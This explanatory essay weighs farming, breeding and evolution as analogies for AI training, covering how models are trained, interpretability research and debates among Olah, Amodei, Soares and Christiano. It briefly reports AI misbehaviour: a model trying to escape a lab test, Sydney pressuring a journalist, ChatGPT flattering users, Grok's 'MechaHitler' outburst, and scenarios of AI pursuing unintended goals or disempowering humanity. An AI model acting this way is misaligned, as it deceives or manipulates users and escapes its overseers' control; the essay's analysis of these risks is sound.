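# Farming, breeding and evolution as analogies for AI training, and whether they help the public understand AI

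## How AI models are trained, and how an analogy explains

Writers and researchers who explain artificial intelligence (AI) to the public often compare making an AI model to something in the living world. The farming analogy likens AI developers to farmers or gardeners, who set the conditions for a crop but do not design the plant in detail. The breeding analogy likens training to artificial selection, in which people choose which plants or animals reproduce. The evolution analogy likens training to natural selection, in which a population changes because heritable variants leave different numbers of offspring, without anyone choosing. All three address how engineers can build an AI model without being able to say in detail how it works. Whether the analogies help depends on what training consists of and what listeners do with them.

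### Pretraining

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a long calculation that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and produces a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The weights start as random values, so the model's first predictions are useless.

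In his February 2026 post *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reduced the procedure to 200 lines of code and wrote that "Everything else is just efficiency." His toy model generates new names. According to The Daily Compress' summary of the post, also titled *microgpt* (2026), the model has 4,192 weights, is trained on 32,000 names, and uses 27 tokens, which are the letters of the alphabet and a marker for the start of a name.

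Training needs a number for how far a prediction is from what it should have been. This number is the loss. For text, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln *p*(actual next token)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. The untrained toy model gives each of its 27 tokens roughly the same probability, 1/27, so its loss starts at about 3.3. The Daily Compress reports that the loss falls to about 2.37 after 1,000 steps of training. That is equivalent to choosing evenly among about eleven characters instead of 27.

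Gradient descent does this work. At each step the program takes a piece of text, computes the loss, and then goes backwards through the calculation to find the slope for every weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If the slope for some weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02; if the slope is negative, the weight rises. Training uses calculus to find the direction of each change, rather than trying several variants. Practical versions of the method, such as the one in microgpt, also use a weight's recent slopes to set the size of its next step.

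Real models differ from the toy mainly in scale. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers trained a model with a billion weights, small by current standards, on 50 billion tokens. Each step used 512 stretches of text of 4,096 tokens each, or about two million tokens in total. The whole run took about 24,000 steps, and every step adjusted all the weights together. This first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, is called pretraining.

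### Post-training

A pretrained model continues text, which is not enough to make it a useful assistant. If a user types a question, the model may continue with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on chosen examples, ratings and tasks, a stage called post-training.

Companies publish little about how they train their models, so the clearest descriptions are of open models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the training stages of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model was pretrained for about 1.9 million steps, then trained for a shorter run on a more select mixture of text, then on examples, on preferences, and finally, in two rounds, on problems with checkable answers. Each stage adjusts the same set of numbers, the model's weights, starting from the values at the end of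 the previous stage.

*WildTrace* (2026) gives the settings that researchers used to train a seven-billion-weight version of the successor, Olmo 3. The model first goes twice through a collection of requests with good answers. The loss is still the one for predicting the next token, but the text now shows an assistant behaving as the developer wishes. The model then trains on pairs of answers to the same request, where a person or another AI system has judged one answer to be better. In this stage, the loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The researchers set the learning rate for this stage to one eightieth of the rate they used for the requests with good answers.

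In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces eight answers to each request and a scoring procedure grades them. Gradient descent then makes the answers that beat the group's average more probable and the others less so. If all eight score the same, the group gives no signal, so *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) kept only tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. It also helps if a computer can do the marking. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) used 92,000 problems in six fields, including mathematics, code and reading tables, and each field had its own checking program. This stage does involve trial and error, but the trials are answers, and training still adjusts a single set of weights.

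After training, a released model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, no matter how many people talk to it, until the developer trains it again.

### What people decide and what nobody writes

People make many choices in building a model. They choose the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation. The settings in microgpt, which include a single layer and sixteen numbers to represent each token, give it 4,192 weights. People also choose the training data and how much of each kind to use. The mixture in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* included 60 per cent web text, 20 per cent mathematics and 7 per cent Wikipedia, and for comparison the researchers also trained one model with ten billion extra tokens and another with four times as many weights. People choose the loss, the learning rate and when to stop. They write the rules for scoring answers. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic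 Post-Training*, a badly formatted answer scored nothing, whatever its content. They also decide which tests a finished model has to pass and whether to release it.

A training run does not always use the settings its developers chose. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports that the configuration file for OLMo 2's second stage sets the strength of a minor term in the loss to one value, but the training program never passes that value on and uses a default ten times as large.

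No person writes a model's individual weights. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to knobs, like a shower's temperature knob, that training turns a little at a time. Models come to do things that nobody explicitly trained them to do, such as producing text that fits what a character in a story knows or does not know (researchers dispute what this proves). Engineers can look up the final value of every weight and the arithmetic it is used in, but they cannot read off from the weights how a model does these things. Researchers have to investigate afterwards, and they have had some success. In several models they found a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Trott contrasts models with a toaster oven, which he does not understand but assumes someone does. The slogan that AI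 is "grown, not built" is an attempt to convey this contrast.

### What a listener does with an analogy

*Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), proposed a theory of how people understand such comparisons. Researchers now generally agree on its core, according to Gentner's encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025). An analogy has a source (Gentner calls it the "base"), which is the familiar thing, and a target, which is the thing that needs explaining. The listener pairs the objects of the source with objects of the target, then carries over the relations between the source objects but not their attributes. In the theory's notation, an attribute takes one argument, as in WET(water), and a relation takes two or more, as in INCREASES-WITH(flow, pressure).

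The standard example is the electric circuit, which teachers often explain as plumbing: the wire is a pipe, the battery a pump, and the resistor a narrow stretch of pipe. Listeners carry over the relations between these parts rather than physical properties such as wetness. Current increases with voltage and decreases with resistance, just as flow increases with pressure and decreases as the pipe narrows. These relations form a connected system, and by what Gentner calls the systematicity principle, people prefer to carry over connected systems rather than isolated facts. This preference makes analogies powerful, because a listener who takes over a whole system learns several things at once.

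The same preference can also lead to false inferences. When part of the system in the source has no counterpart yet in the target, listeners supply one, whether or not the speaker had it in mind. Gentner points out that these inferences may be wrong, and that people have to check that they fit the structure of the comparison and don't contradict what is already known about the target. Newcomers most need the analogy but are the least able to correct it, because they know almost nothing about the target that a false inference could contradict.

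Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, tested whether people reason with such comparisons or only borrow the vocabulary. One test case was a pair of resistors side by side, where the water picture tends to mislead. The pair lets through more current than one resistor does. People who think of water tend to see two obstacles and expect less current, while people who think of a crowd passing through gates tend to see a second gate and expect more. In a first experiment, 15 students who already held one picture or the other differed in roughly this way. The water group did better on batteries and the crowd group on resistors, though the difference was at the very edge of statistical significance.

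In a second experiment, the researchers taught 18 students either a water version of the analogy or a crowd version, in which mice ran through gates and a loudspeaker urged them on. Students in the crowd group answered that the current would be at least as high with two resistors as with one 93 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent in the water groups. When the researchers counted only answers that the current would be higher, the gap could have been due to chance. The sample is small, but the direction of the result fits the theory, and students would find it hard to answer such questions by repeating the words of the analogy.

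One prediction failed, and that is perhaps the more useful result. Students who learned to think of batteries as water tanks were expected to see that two tanks at the same height give no more pressure than one, and so that two batteries side by side give no more voltage than one. They did no better than the other students. When Gentner and Gentner checked what the students knew about the tanks themselves, only about a third of the answers were right. People can't learn a relation from an analogy if they don't know that relation in the source. Comparing AI training to evolution therefore helps people only as far as they understand evolution.

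### Rival comparisons and a common test

Farming, breeding and evolution are three of many analogies for AI. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists 55, though Maas does not claim that the list is complete. Some describe what AI is, such as a brain or an alien. Others describe how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what effects it has. "Evolutionary process" is among the analogies for how AI works, and Maas notes that it draws policymakers' attention to unpredictable results and to "perverse" solutions, which satisfy a measure but miss its purpose. The list also includes "organism" and "animal", but not farming or breeding.

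Policy scholars care about these choices because a comparison can determine which rules seem to apply. Maas traces how metaphors influence the funding of inventions, the agendas of legislatures and the reasoning of judges. One of his cases is a dispute over what training does. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the programs as sophisticated collage tools that hold compressed copies of the training pictures. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The makers are copying under the artists' description, but under the critics' description training either falls outside copyright law or counts as fair use.

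An analogy offered as an explanation of AI training can be wrong, because each relation the listener carries over from it either holds for training or doesn't, and anyone who knows the procedure can check. Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That may be right for choosing a legal category, but it is too lenient for explaining training.

His review also describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, though law and order still had the majority in both groups. The metaphor changed which measures people favoured, but the result doesn't show that either group could explain the causes of crime more accurately. The experiment measured attitude, which in the case of AI means how worried,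 trusting or supportive a person is. Gentner and Gentner's questions about resistors had right answers, so they measured understanding, the ability to say or predict correctly how something works. An analogy may change one without changing the other, so a speaker who sees an audience grow alarmed or calm can tell little from that about what the audience now knows.

The same three questions apply to growing, breeding and evolution as analogies. Which relations in the original process have a true counterpart in training? Which conclusions will listeners draw that are false of training? What can listeners predict about an AI model that they could not predict before? The third question follows from what Collins and Gentner observed in people reasoning about evaporation, that a good analogy gives people a mental model they can "run" to work out what will happen in a new situation. Questions that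 test this for AI need no mathematics. For example, can an engineer open up a model that gives bad advice and correct the line where someone wrote it? Do the weights of a released chatbot change while people are talking to it? Someone who has understood training will answer no to both.

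## Growing: the AI developer as farmer

### How the saying spread

Programmers talked about growing software long before chatbots existed. In his well-known essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks complained that programs had become too complicated to specify accurately in advance or build without faults, and he urged his colleagues to study living things. *Growing Software* (2025) quotes the passage. Brooks wanted programmers to start with a small program that runs and keep adding to it, writing every line themselves. AI researchers who say they grow their models mean, by contrast, that nobody writes the models line by line.

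Much of the current usage goes back to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Olah helped found mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies which parts of a trained model do what. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, he says of neural networks, which include language models, that "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them". In his analogy, the architecture is a scaffold, the loss is a light, and circuits grow along the scaffold towards the light. Circuits are his word for connected parts of a model that together do some job. He uses the image to encourage curiosity about models. They can write essays and translate, but nobody knows how to write a program that does these things directly, so he thinks somebody ought to look inside. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going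 on inside neural networks*, he made the same appeal using the analogy of an alien organism that lands on Earth.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the saying to policymakers. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said that "we grow them more than we build them" and compared a model to a child's developing brain. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he credited Olah and added comparisons to a plant and a bacterial colony. A footnote explains that a grower chooses the plant's species, provides water and sunlight and puts up a trellis, and that these choices determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. AI developers likewise choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Also in April 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* quoted Martin Wattenberg of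 Harvard University on a gardener who waters and weeds around a tomato plant but has no idea how it works.

The comparison reached its largest audience through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI. The second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", according to the book's web page *Resources for Chapter 2*. A month after the book came out, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a talk at a conference in Berkeley and then sent it to the readers of his newsletter. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) calls AI "more akin to something grown than something made". Like Olah, he uses the image of a scaffold, which developers stick in the ground and from which something grows that is too complex for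 them to have designed.

By then, people other than its inventors were spreading the phrase. Bhattacharya (2025), in *We don't craft AI, we grow it*, explained it to readers of a trade publication for IT managers. A Romanian column, Digi24's *Când inteligența crește fără biologie* ("When intelligence grows without biology"), turned it into an image of an organism in a greenhouse. Twyman, in *AI Is Grown, Not Built*, took it from a paper on briefing British lawmakers, who had been hearing it from the campaign group ControlAI. In *AI Is Growing Faster Than We Are*, a blogger paraphrases Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as saying that training is more like growing a mind than building a machine. Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, tells general readers that AI belongs with domesticated plants and animals rather than with cars and dishwashers,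 because an engineer could explain every part of a car.

These people agree on the comparison but draw very different advice from it. Olah wants more scientists to study models. Amodei wants money for interpretability, light transparency rules, and limits on chip exports to China. Clark wants companies to publish what they know and listen to the public's fears, while Soares wants a treaty to ban the race to superintelligence. The comparison can't support all of this advice by itself, so each recommendation must rest mostly on other premises.

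### The argument, step by step

The argument that usually accompanies the comparison has four steps:

1. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line.
2. Developers set the conditions of training, and the mechanism forms under those conditions.
3. So developers do not understand the mechanism.
4. So they cannot guarantee the behaviour.

Soares explains the first two well and accurately. In an interview with the podcaster Jim Rutt (*Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*), he says that people wrote and understand the program that does the training, but what talks to users is the product of that training. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he adds that when a model tries to escape during a laboratory test, nobody can find a line of code that sets "escape lab" to true and change it to false.

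The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Mind Matters's review of the book (2025) supplies the missing premise: "When we craft something we know how it works". People who maintain large computer programs may doubt that. Brooks complained that programmers could not get the faults out of programs even though they had written every line. People can also understand something that nobody designed, as biologists understand a good deal about the heart. Amodei allows for this in his footnote, where he groups AI with economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain, which people understand in principle, and can sometimes control, without understanding them in detail.

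The fourth step doesn't follow from the third either. Trott lists anaesthesia among the things people understand less well than toaster ovens, yet anaesthetists put patients to sleep and wake them again very dependably, because they have long experience with the drugs and watch each patient throughout. Understanding also doesn't always bring control, since meteorologists can explain a hurricane but can't turn one round. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point for AI in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, where they write that reading what goes on in an AI's head would not automatically let anyone arrange it to their liking.

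"Not designed in detail", "not understood" and "not controllable" are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Popular versions of the analogy tend to treat them as one. Bhattacharya starts reasonably, with gardeners who prepare the soil. A few paragraphs later, he claims that no better tool could ever close the gap in understanding because the processes are too complex for human minds. Soon after that, he describes control as "negotiation". He offers no separate evidence for either of the later claims.

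Amodei comes close to a more careful version of the last step. Developers can test a model on only a tiny share of the requests it will get, so they have to extrapolate to the rest. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands up can work out what it will do under a load that nobody has tried, but developers mostly lack that kind of knowledge about models, so they struggle to rule out bad behaviour that hasn't appeared in a test. This is a good reason for caution, but being unable to rule out bad behaviour is a weaker claim than being unable to control a model. Soares and Yudkowsky go further and predict that capable AIs will pursue goals of their own, relying on a separate argument from human evolution.

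### Seeds, wheat and yoghurt

People interpret a comparison with farming according to what they think farming is like. Twyman remembers the peach trees, beans and watermelons behind his uncle's house, which grew "impervious to rhyme or reason", and concludes that not even the people in charge of AI understand how it works. A commercial wheat grower could hear the same comparison and conclude that AI is a dependable product with a known yield. Gentner and Gentner's students had trouble with the water tanks because they didn't understand the source of the analogy, whereas listeners here know farming, but in different ways, and the speaker doesn't control how they will take the comparison.

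The seed is the part of the analogy that fits worst. A tomato seed carries a genome inherited from earlier tomato plants, which is why it grows into a tomato and not a bean. Soil and water affect how big and healthy the plant is. A model's starting weights are random numbers that carry no such inheritance. Trott counts them among the conditions that engineers set, and notes that programmers sometimes call them the "random seed", but the two share only a name. Models that start from different random numbers usually turn out much alike if they have the same architecture and are trained on the same data.

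Olah has evidence for this from image-recognition models, in which the same parts form again and again. For example, every one that researchers examine has detectors for curves. His group also checked several networks for a neuron (one of the small units of the calculation) that responded to Donald Trump's face and name, and found one in each. Only some had one for Obama or Clinton. Olah attributes this to everybody talking about Trump at the time. The training data put that neuron there, so if anything in AI training acts as a genome, it is the data together with the loss, and developers choose both. Someone who takes the farming analogy literally will think that developers have as little influence on a model's character as a gardener has on a tomato plant's species. Amodei partly avoids this problem, because his grower also picks the species.

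Quanta Magazine makes a mild version of the mistake when it describes researchers, once training is under way, as about as involved as a gardener watching a tomato plant grow. The comparison is roughly right for a stretch of pretraining but not for post-training, where people keep making choices from one stage to the next.

The farming analogy also makes AI look more predictable than it is. A farmer who sows wheat knows that wheat will come up and roughly how much, because people have sown nearly identical seed in similar fields many times before. A developer who trains a larger model than any before it has no such experience to go by. Clark writes that each time a company grows a larger system, it runs tests and finds that the system can do more. Developers can forecast the loss quite well, because the scaling laws, which Clark says have held so far, describe how it falls as they add computing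 power, data and weights. But that forecast doesn't tell them which new things the model will be able to do. Wheat, which Ruby uses to show how unlike a machine AI is, may therefore be too reassuring an example.

Amodei's bacterial colony raises a harder case, yoghurt, which is also a colony of bacteria. A dairy can't say what each bacterium is doing, and people made yoghurt for thousands of years without knowing that bacteria existed. Yet the pots come out the same, because the dairy uses the same culture every time, keeps the milk at the same temperature and checks the batches. A grower with enough experience and a narrow enough purpose can therefore guarantee the result.

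Every copy of a released model is identical, so its copies are even more uniform than yoghurt. But yoghurt has more or less one use, which the dairy can test for, while a chatbot gets requests about tax, chemistry and divorce. Some of these come from people trying to trick it, and Amodei writes that experiment is the only way to discover such tricks. A chatbot's behaviour is therefore hard to guarantee largely because it has so many uses and developers know so little about how it works. Comparing AI to crops or cultures would not lead a listener to that explanation.

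The word "grown" also suggests something alive that goes on growing. Clark builds on this, calling AI "a real and mysterious creature" and comparing it to a pile of clothes on a bedroom chair that begins to move. He explains in a preamble that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are self-aware, only on the fact that something very complicated is happening inside them. Listeners who remember the creature but not the preamble may well think that a chatbot keeps developing by itself while they talk to it, though its weights no longer change.

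### The parts that somebody did write

A chatbot is more than a trained model. The company that runs it also writes a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before each conversation, and usually adds filters that check what goes in and what comes out. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that some users were getting frustrated with Claude, so the company added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to point them to the thumbs-down button, which sends feedback to Anthropic. She thought it helped.

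Soares leaves these parts out when it suits his contrast, or treats them as weak. He says on Clearer Thinking that when a version of ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI could only "ask nicely" through the system prompt, which largely didn't work. But OpenAI also restored the previous version within days, which didn't require understanding the weights. His other example is from July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Soares attributes this to an attempt at retraining and told Rutt that nobody can find the lines responsible and change them. But xAI said the language model had not changed. The company traced the outburst to instructions in the surrounding software and removed them.

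The Grok case still gives Soares some support. If xAI's account is right, a few sentences of plain English had an effect that their writers didn't foresee, because the sentences act through a model that nobody designed in detail. But listeners should not conclude that every behaviour of a chatbot grew and that nobody at the company decided anything. Salvaggio (2026), in *The System From Nowhere*, objects to talk about AI that leaves out its origin as a consciously designed product.

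### How much of the mechanism researchers can read

People have made extreme claims in both directions about how well anyone understands the inside of AI models. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of models being black boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares recount how Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any researcher in the field should have known this was false. One of the firm's partners later conceded that it wasn't true. Bhattacharya, by contrast, writes that nobody can look inside a model and point to where its knowledge of physics is stored. Yet Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have pinpointed where language models store certain facts.

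Researchers can read and change every number in the model, which no gardener can do with the cells of a plant. They can also record its activations, the intermediate results it computes for a particular request. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of somebody's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers are still not an explanation.

In small, old vision models, researchers can sometimes work out a mechanism directly from the weights. Olah spent years studying one from 2015 with about 10,000 neurons. Its car detector has strong connections to detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and it responds to windows above and wheels below. Nobody wrote this method for recognising a car, but Olah could read it from the weights. Many other neurons can't be understood this way, because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and so spreads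 the concepts out. A little information about cars may be stored in neurons that respond mainly to dogs.

With a technique called a sparse autoencoder, researchers can separate many of these mixtures into cleaner units called features. Anthropic found over 30 million of them in a medium-sized Claude model. Researchers can then turn a feature up or down. When they turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Amodei also describes circuits that link features into steps. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and then "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Other circuits show that the model plans rhymes ahead when it writes poetry.

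Sometimes this is enough to find a fault and correct it. In 2024 many language models kept answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce gathered statistics on what activated each part of a small open model, and had another AI summarise them in English. They then gave the model the question and looked at which parts responded. Some of the parts that responded most strongly were linked to the attacks of 11 September, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration, applauded hard, but also remarked that anyone could have fixed the same fault in a five-line program without months of research.

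The method does not always work this well. Researchers have switched off one part of a model and seen other parts take over its function. They have changed a fact stored in a model by editing a part other than the one where the fact appeared to be stored. They have also seen models use different procedures for slight variations of the same task. A Bulgarian news report, Dir.bg's *Учените започнаха да изучават AI моделите като живи организми* ("Scientists have begun to study AI models as living organisms"), describes an experiment in which a model processed the sentences "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red" as different kinds of task, rather than checking both against a single internal picture of bananas. This may be one reason why models contradict themselves.

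People disagree about how much interpretability has achieved. Twyman quotes Amodei as saying that people perhaps understand 3 per cent of how AI systems work. The figures in Amodei's essay happen to give the same share. He thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, and 30 million is 3 per cent of a billion. But a list of concepts is little help in predicting what a model will do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares set a stricter standard. They say the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have fully explained what every number in it meant. They put what interpretability has achieved at less than a thousandth of that, but admit they did not calculate the figure.

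Rutt suggested to Soares that the book overstates how opaque models are. Soares answered that understanding had gone from one part in a hundred to two in a thousand, because researchers know twice as much about something ten times as big. As a test, he proposed explaining what went on inside Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot that in 2023 told a New York Times journalist it loved him and tried to break up his marriage. He had yet to see a paper that did this in detail, though Sydney was perhaps a hundred times smaller than current models. This test seems a better measure than any percentage because it requires explaining something a chatbot really did.

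Some specialists have lowered their aims. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of work have failed to give insight into how AI behaves, and notes that Google DeepMind decided in March 2025 to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda had hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. His interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that by July 2025 he no longer expected that, but thought that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be useful alongside other safety methods. In April 2025, Amodei was more hopeful, expecting something like a reliable brain scan for AI within five to ten years. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) takes a writer who has never coded through the inside of a language model to show that the label "black box" is exaggerated. The piece is right that people can look inside, but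 understanding the numbers is harder than seeing them.

"Nobody understands how AI works" is therefore no longer a good summary, if it ever was. Trott thinks the slogan "grown, not made" has one strength, which is that "grow" can describe what a plant does or what a farmer does to it. A listener learns in three words that people created the system but lack the usual control over it. But the listener doesn't learn what we don't understand about the system, or why. To explain that, Trott imagines engineers adjusting a machine of cogs and levers until it gives off the right patterns of exhaust fumes. To their surprise, it has also learned to drive. They know what they trained it for and every adjustment they made, but they still can't say which cogs steer it.

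Trott decides to avoid the metaphor where he can and to say plainly that engineers don't always know why or how a model does things they didn't train it to do. Researchers can explain how for one case at a time, as they did by tracing the Dallas circuit. Explanations of why such abilities appear at all are mainly hypotheses, for example that having to predict text well pushes a model towards reconstructing whatever produced the text.

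## Breeding: training as artificial selection

Artificial selection means changing plants or animals over many generations by choosing which ones become parents. Breeders have used it to produce tiny dogs and cows that give far more milk. It works only if the members of a population differ, parents pass some of those differences on, and somebody chooses. In the breeding analogy, the AI developer does the choosing. Developers have more say over what kind of thing results than a gardener, who takes plants much as they are, but they still don't design its insides, just as people bred greyhounds and sheepdogs long before anyone knew what a gene was.

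### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with a short equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole herd. R, the response, is the offspring's average minus that same herd average. Heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. If a herd averages 100 on some measure and the farmer breeds only from animals that average 110, S is 10. With a heritability of 0.3, R is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the next generation averages 103.

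The other seven points disappear because the parents owed them to things they can't pass on, such as better feed or good luck. As the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* explains, an animal's performance is an imperfect guide to what its offspring will inherit, so the offspring of exceptional parents are usually less exceptional. The result therefore depends as much on heritability as on the farmer's choice. In *Predicting the Response to Selection*, an example from another genetics textbook, a dairy herd averages 80 litres of milk and the farmer breeds from cows that average 120. The next generation would average 92 litres with a heritability of 0.3, and 104 with a heritability of 0.6.

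The equation is a good guide for a few generations, but selection changes the genetic variation it works on, so long-term results are extremely hard to predict. Even in one generation, each sex can change in the opposite direction from the one the breeder selected. The chapter gives an example using measured rates of inheritance for the number of bristles on a fruit fly's abdomen. If the chosen fathers have two more bristles than average and the chosen mothers have one fewer, the expected result is daughters with about half a bristle more and sons with slightly fewer. Natural selection can also work against the breeder's choice if the most extreme animals are less fertile.

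Selection on one trait can also change another that nobody is measuring. Geneticists use a related equation, R = Gβ, for several traits at once. In the same herd, suppose the measure has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 100, of which 30 is heritable. The strength of selection, β, is S divided by the variance, or 10/100 = 0.1. The response is 30 × 0.1 = 3, as before. If the genes that raise this measure also tend to make animals nervous, the genetic covariance between the measure and a score for calmness might be −10. Calmness then changes by −10 × 0.1 = −1, so the herd becomes slightly more nervous although the farmer never considered temperament.

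### Turing's child machine

People have compared making intelligent machines to selecting living things for almost as long as computers have existed. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might write a program to imitate an adult mind if they worked steadily for fifty years and threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker way, so he suggested writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then educating it.

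Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and keep the better design. In his comparison with evolution, the machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He called this evolution, but it is closer to breeding because a person decides which variant survives.

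Turing expected his process to be faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival of the fittest measures advantages slowly, and an intelligent experimenter can speed this up. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Cattle breeders in 1950 could speed up selection, but they couldn't design a change to fix a particular weakness.

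However, his comparison covers only part of making a machine, because selection picks the design of the child and education is a separate process. In current practice, selection corresponds to researchers trying out architectures, learning rates and data mixtures and keeping whatever works, while education corresponds to a training run. An online commentary, *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, makes nearly the same distinction, comparing evolution to the whole field of machine-learning research and training to what an animal learns in its lifetime. People who call training itself a kind of breeding are therefore applying the comparison where it fits less well.

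Turing also foresaw that a teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Breeders similarly know what their animals tend to do without having to study their brains.

### Breeding people for friendliness

Most of the recent interest in breeding comes from a dispute about evolution. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. He concludes that training may also produce AI systems with goals that nobody intended. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training models on human ratings, answered him in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He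 thinks animal breeding is a better analogy and supports "a different and much more tentative conclusion".

Paul Christiano imagines somebody breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. He thinks such people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully and without interruption, he thinks it would plausibly fail only at a level far beyond present human abilities. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports a similar view, that people could breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were also friendly and docile.

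The argument is appealing partly because docility is a modest target. A breeder can check every day whether an animal accepts handling, but would hardly know how to check whether it cares about justice. Christiano's claim also depends on two other opinions in the same post. He expects developers to keep training their systems as the systems gradually become more capable, so that good behaviour never has to survive a sudden jump in capability. He also thinks that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. If both are true, breeders who are less clever than their animals can still judge them, at least for a while, and can get help from the animals they already trust.

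Nobody has run anything like this experiment, so the argument mainly shows that the inference from evolution is less secure than it sounds. Christiano doesn't claim that it proves AI will be safe. In the same post, he says there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity.

### Choosing the pasture as well as the parents

Defenders of the analogy have since added that breeders decide where their animals live and what work they do, as well as which of them reproduce. A shepherd, for example, judges a sheepdog by how it works among sheep. Developers likewise choose a model's data, tasks and scoring rules. The commentary that likened evolution to the research field contrasts this with nature: evolution can set up the brain's built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of sugar, but each person then learns from whatever they happen to experience. Evolution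 can't withdraw a reward that someone got for the wrong thing, or supply more examples where someone has gone wrong, but developers do both when they train a model.

On this view, the fair test of a dog is how it behaves around people, because breeding fitted dogs to life with them. Most dogs pass this test, and owners don't mind that a spaniel doesn't try to have as many puppies as possible. By the same reasoning, the usual complaint that humans don't try to maximise their descendants is irrelevant. People should ask how a model behaves in the situations its developers trained it for, and should not expect it to pursue a low loss by every possible means.

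This is a fair correction, but it helps least with the cases that worry people most. A spaniel lives in much the same kind of home as its ancestors did, whereas a chatbot gets requests that its developers never imagined, and some companies now let models run programs and send messages for hours without supervision. It would also be odd to model a powerful AI on a dog, however devoted. Even supporters of the analogy admit that an immensely capable creature with a dog's affections might start replacing its owners with better ones.

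### Foxes and hens

The best-known attempt to breed for friendliness began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding fur-farm silver foxes at an institute in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the work with him and continued it after his death, chose the parents by how each young fox reacted when a person offered it food and tried to touch it. About one in five females and at most one in twenty males became parents. The staff did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any new friendliness would be inherited. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups whined for attention and licked people like dogs. By the late 1990s, at least 70 per cent did.

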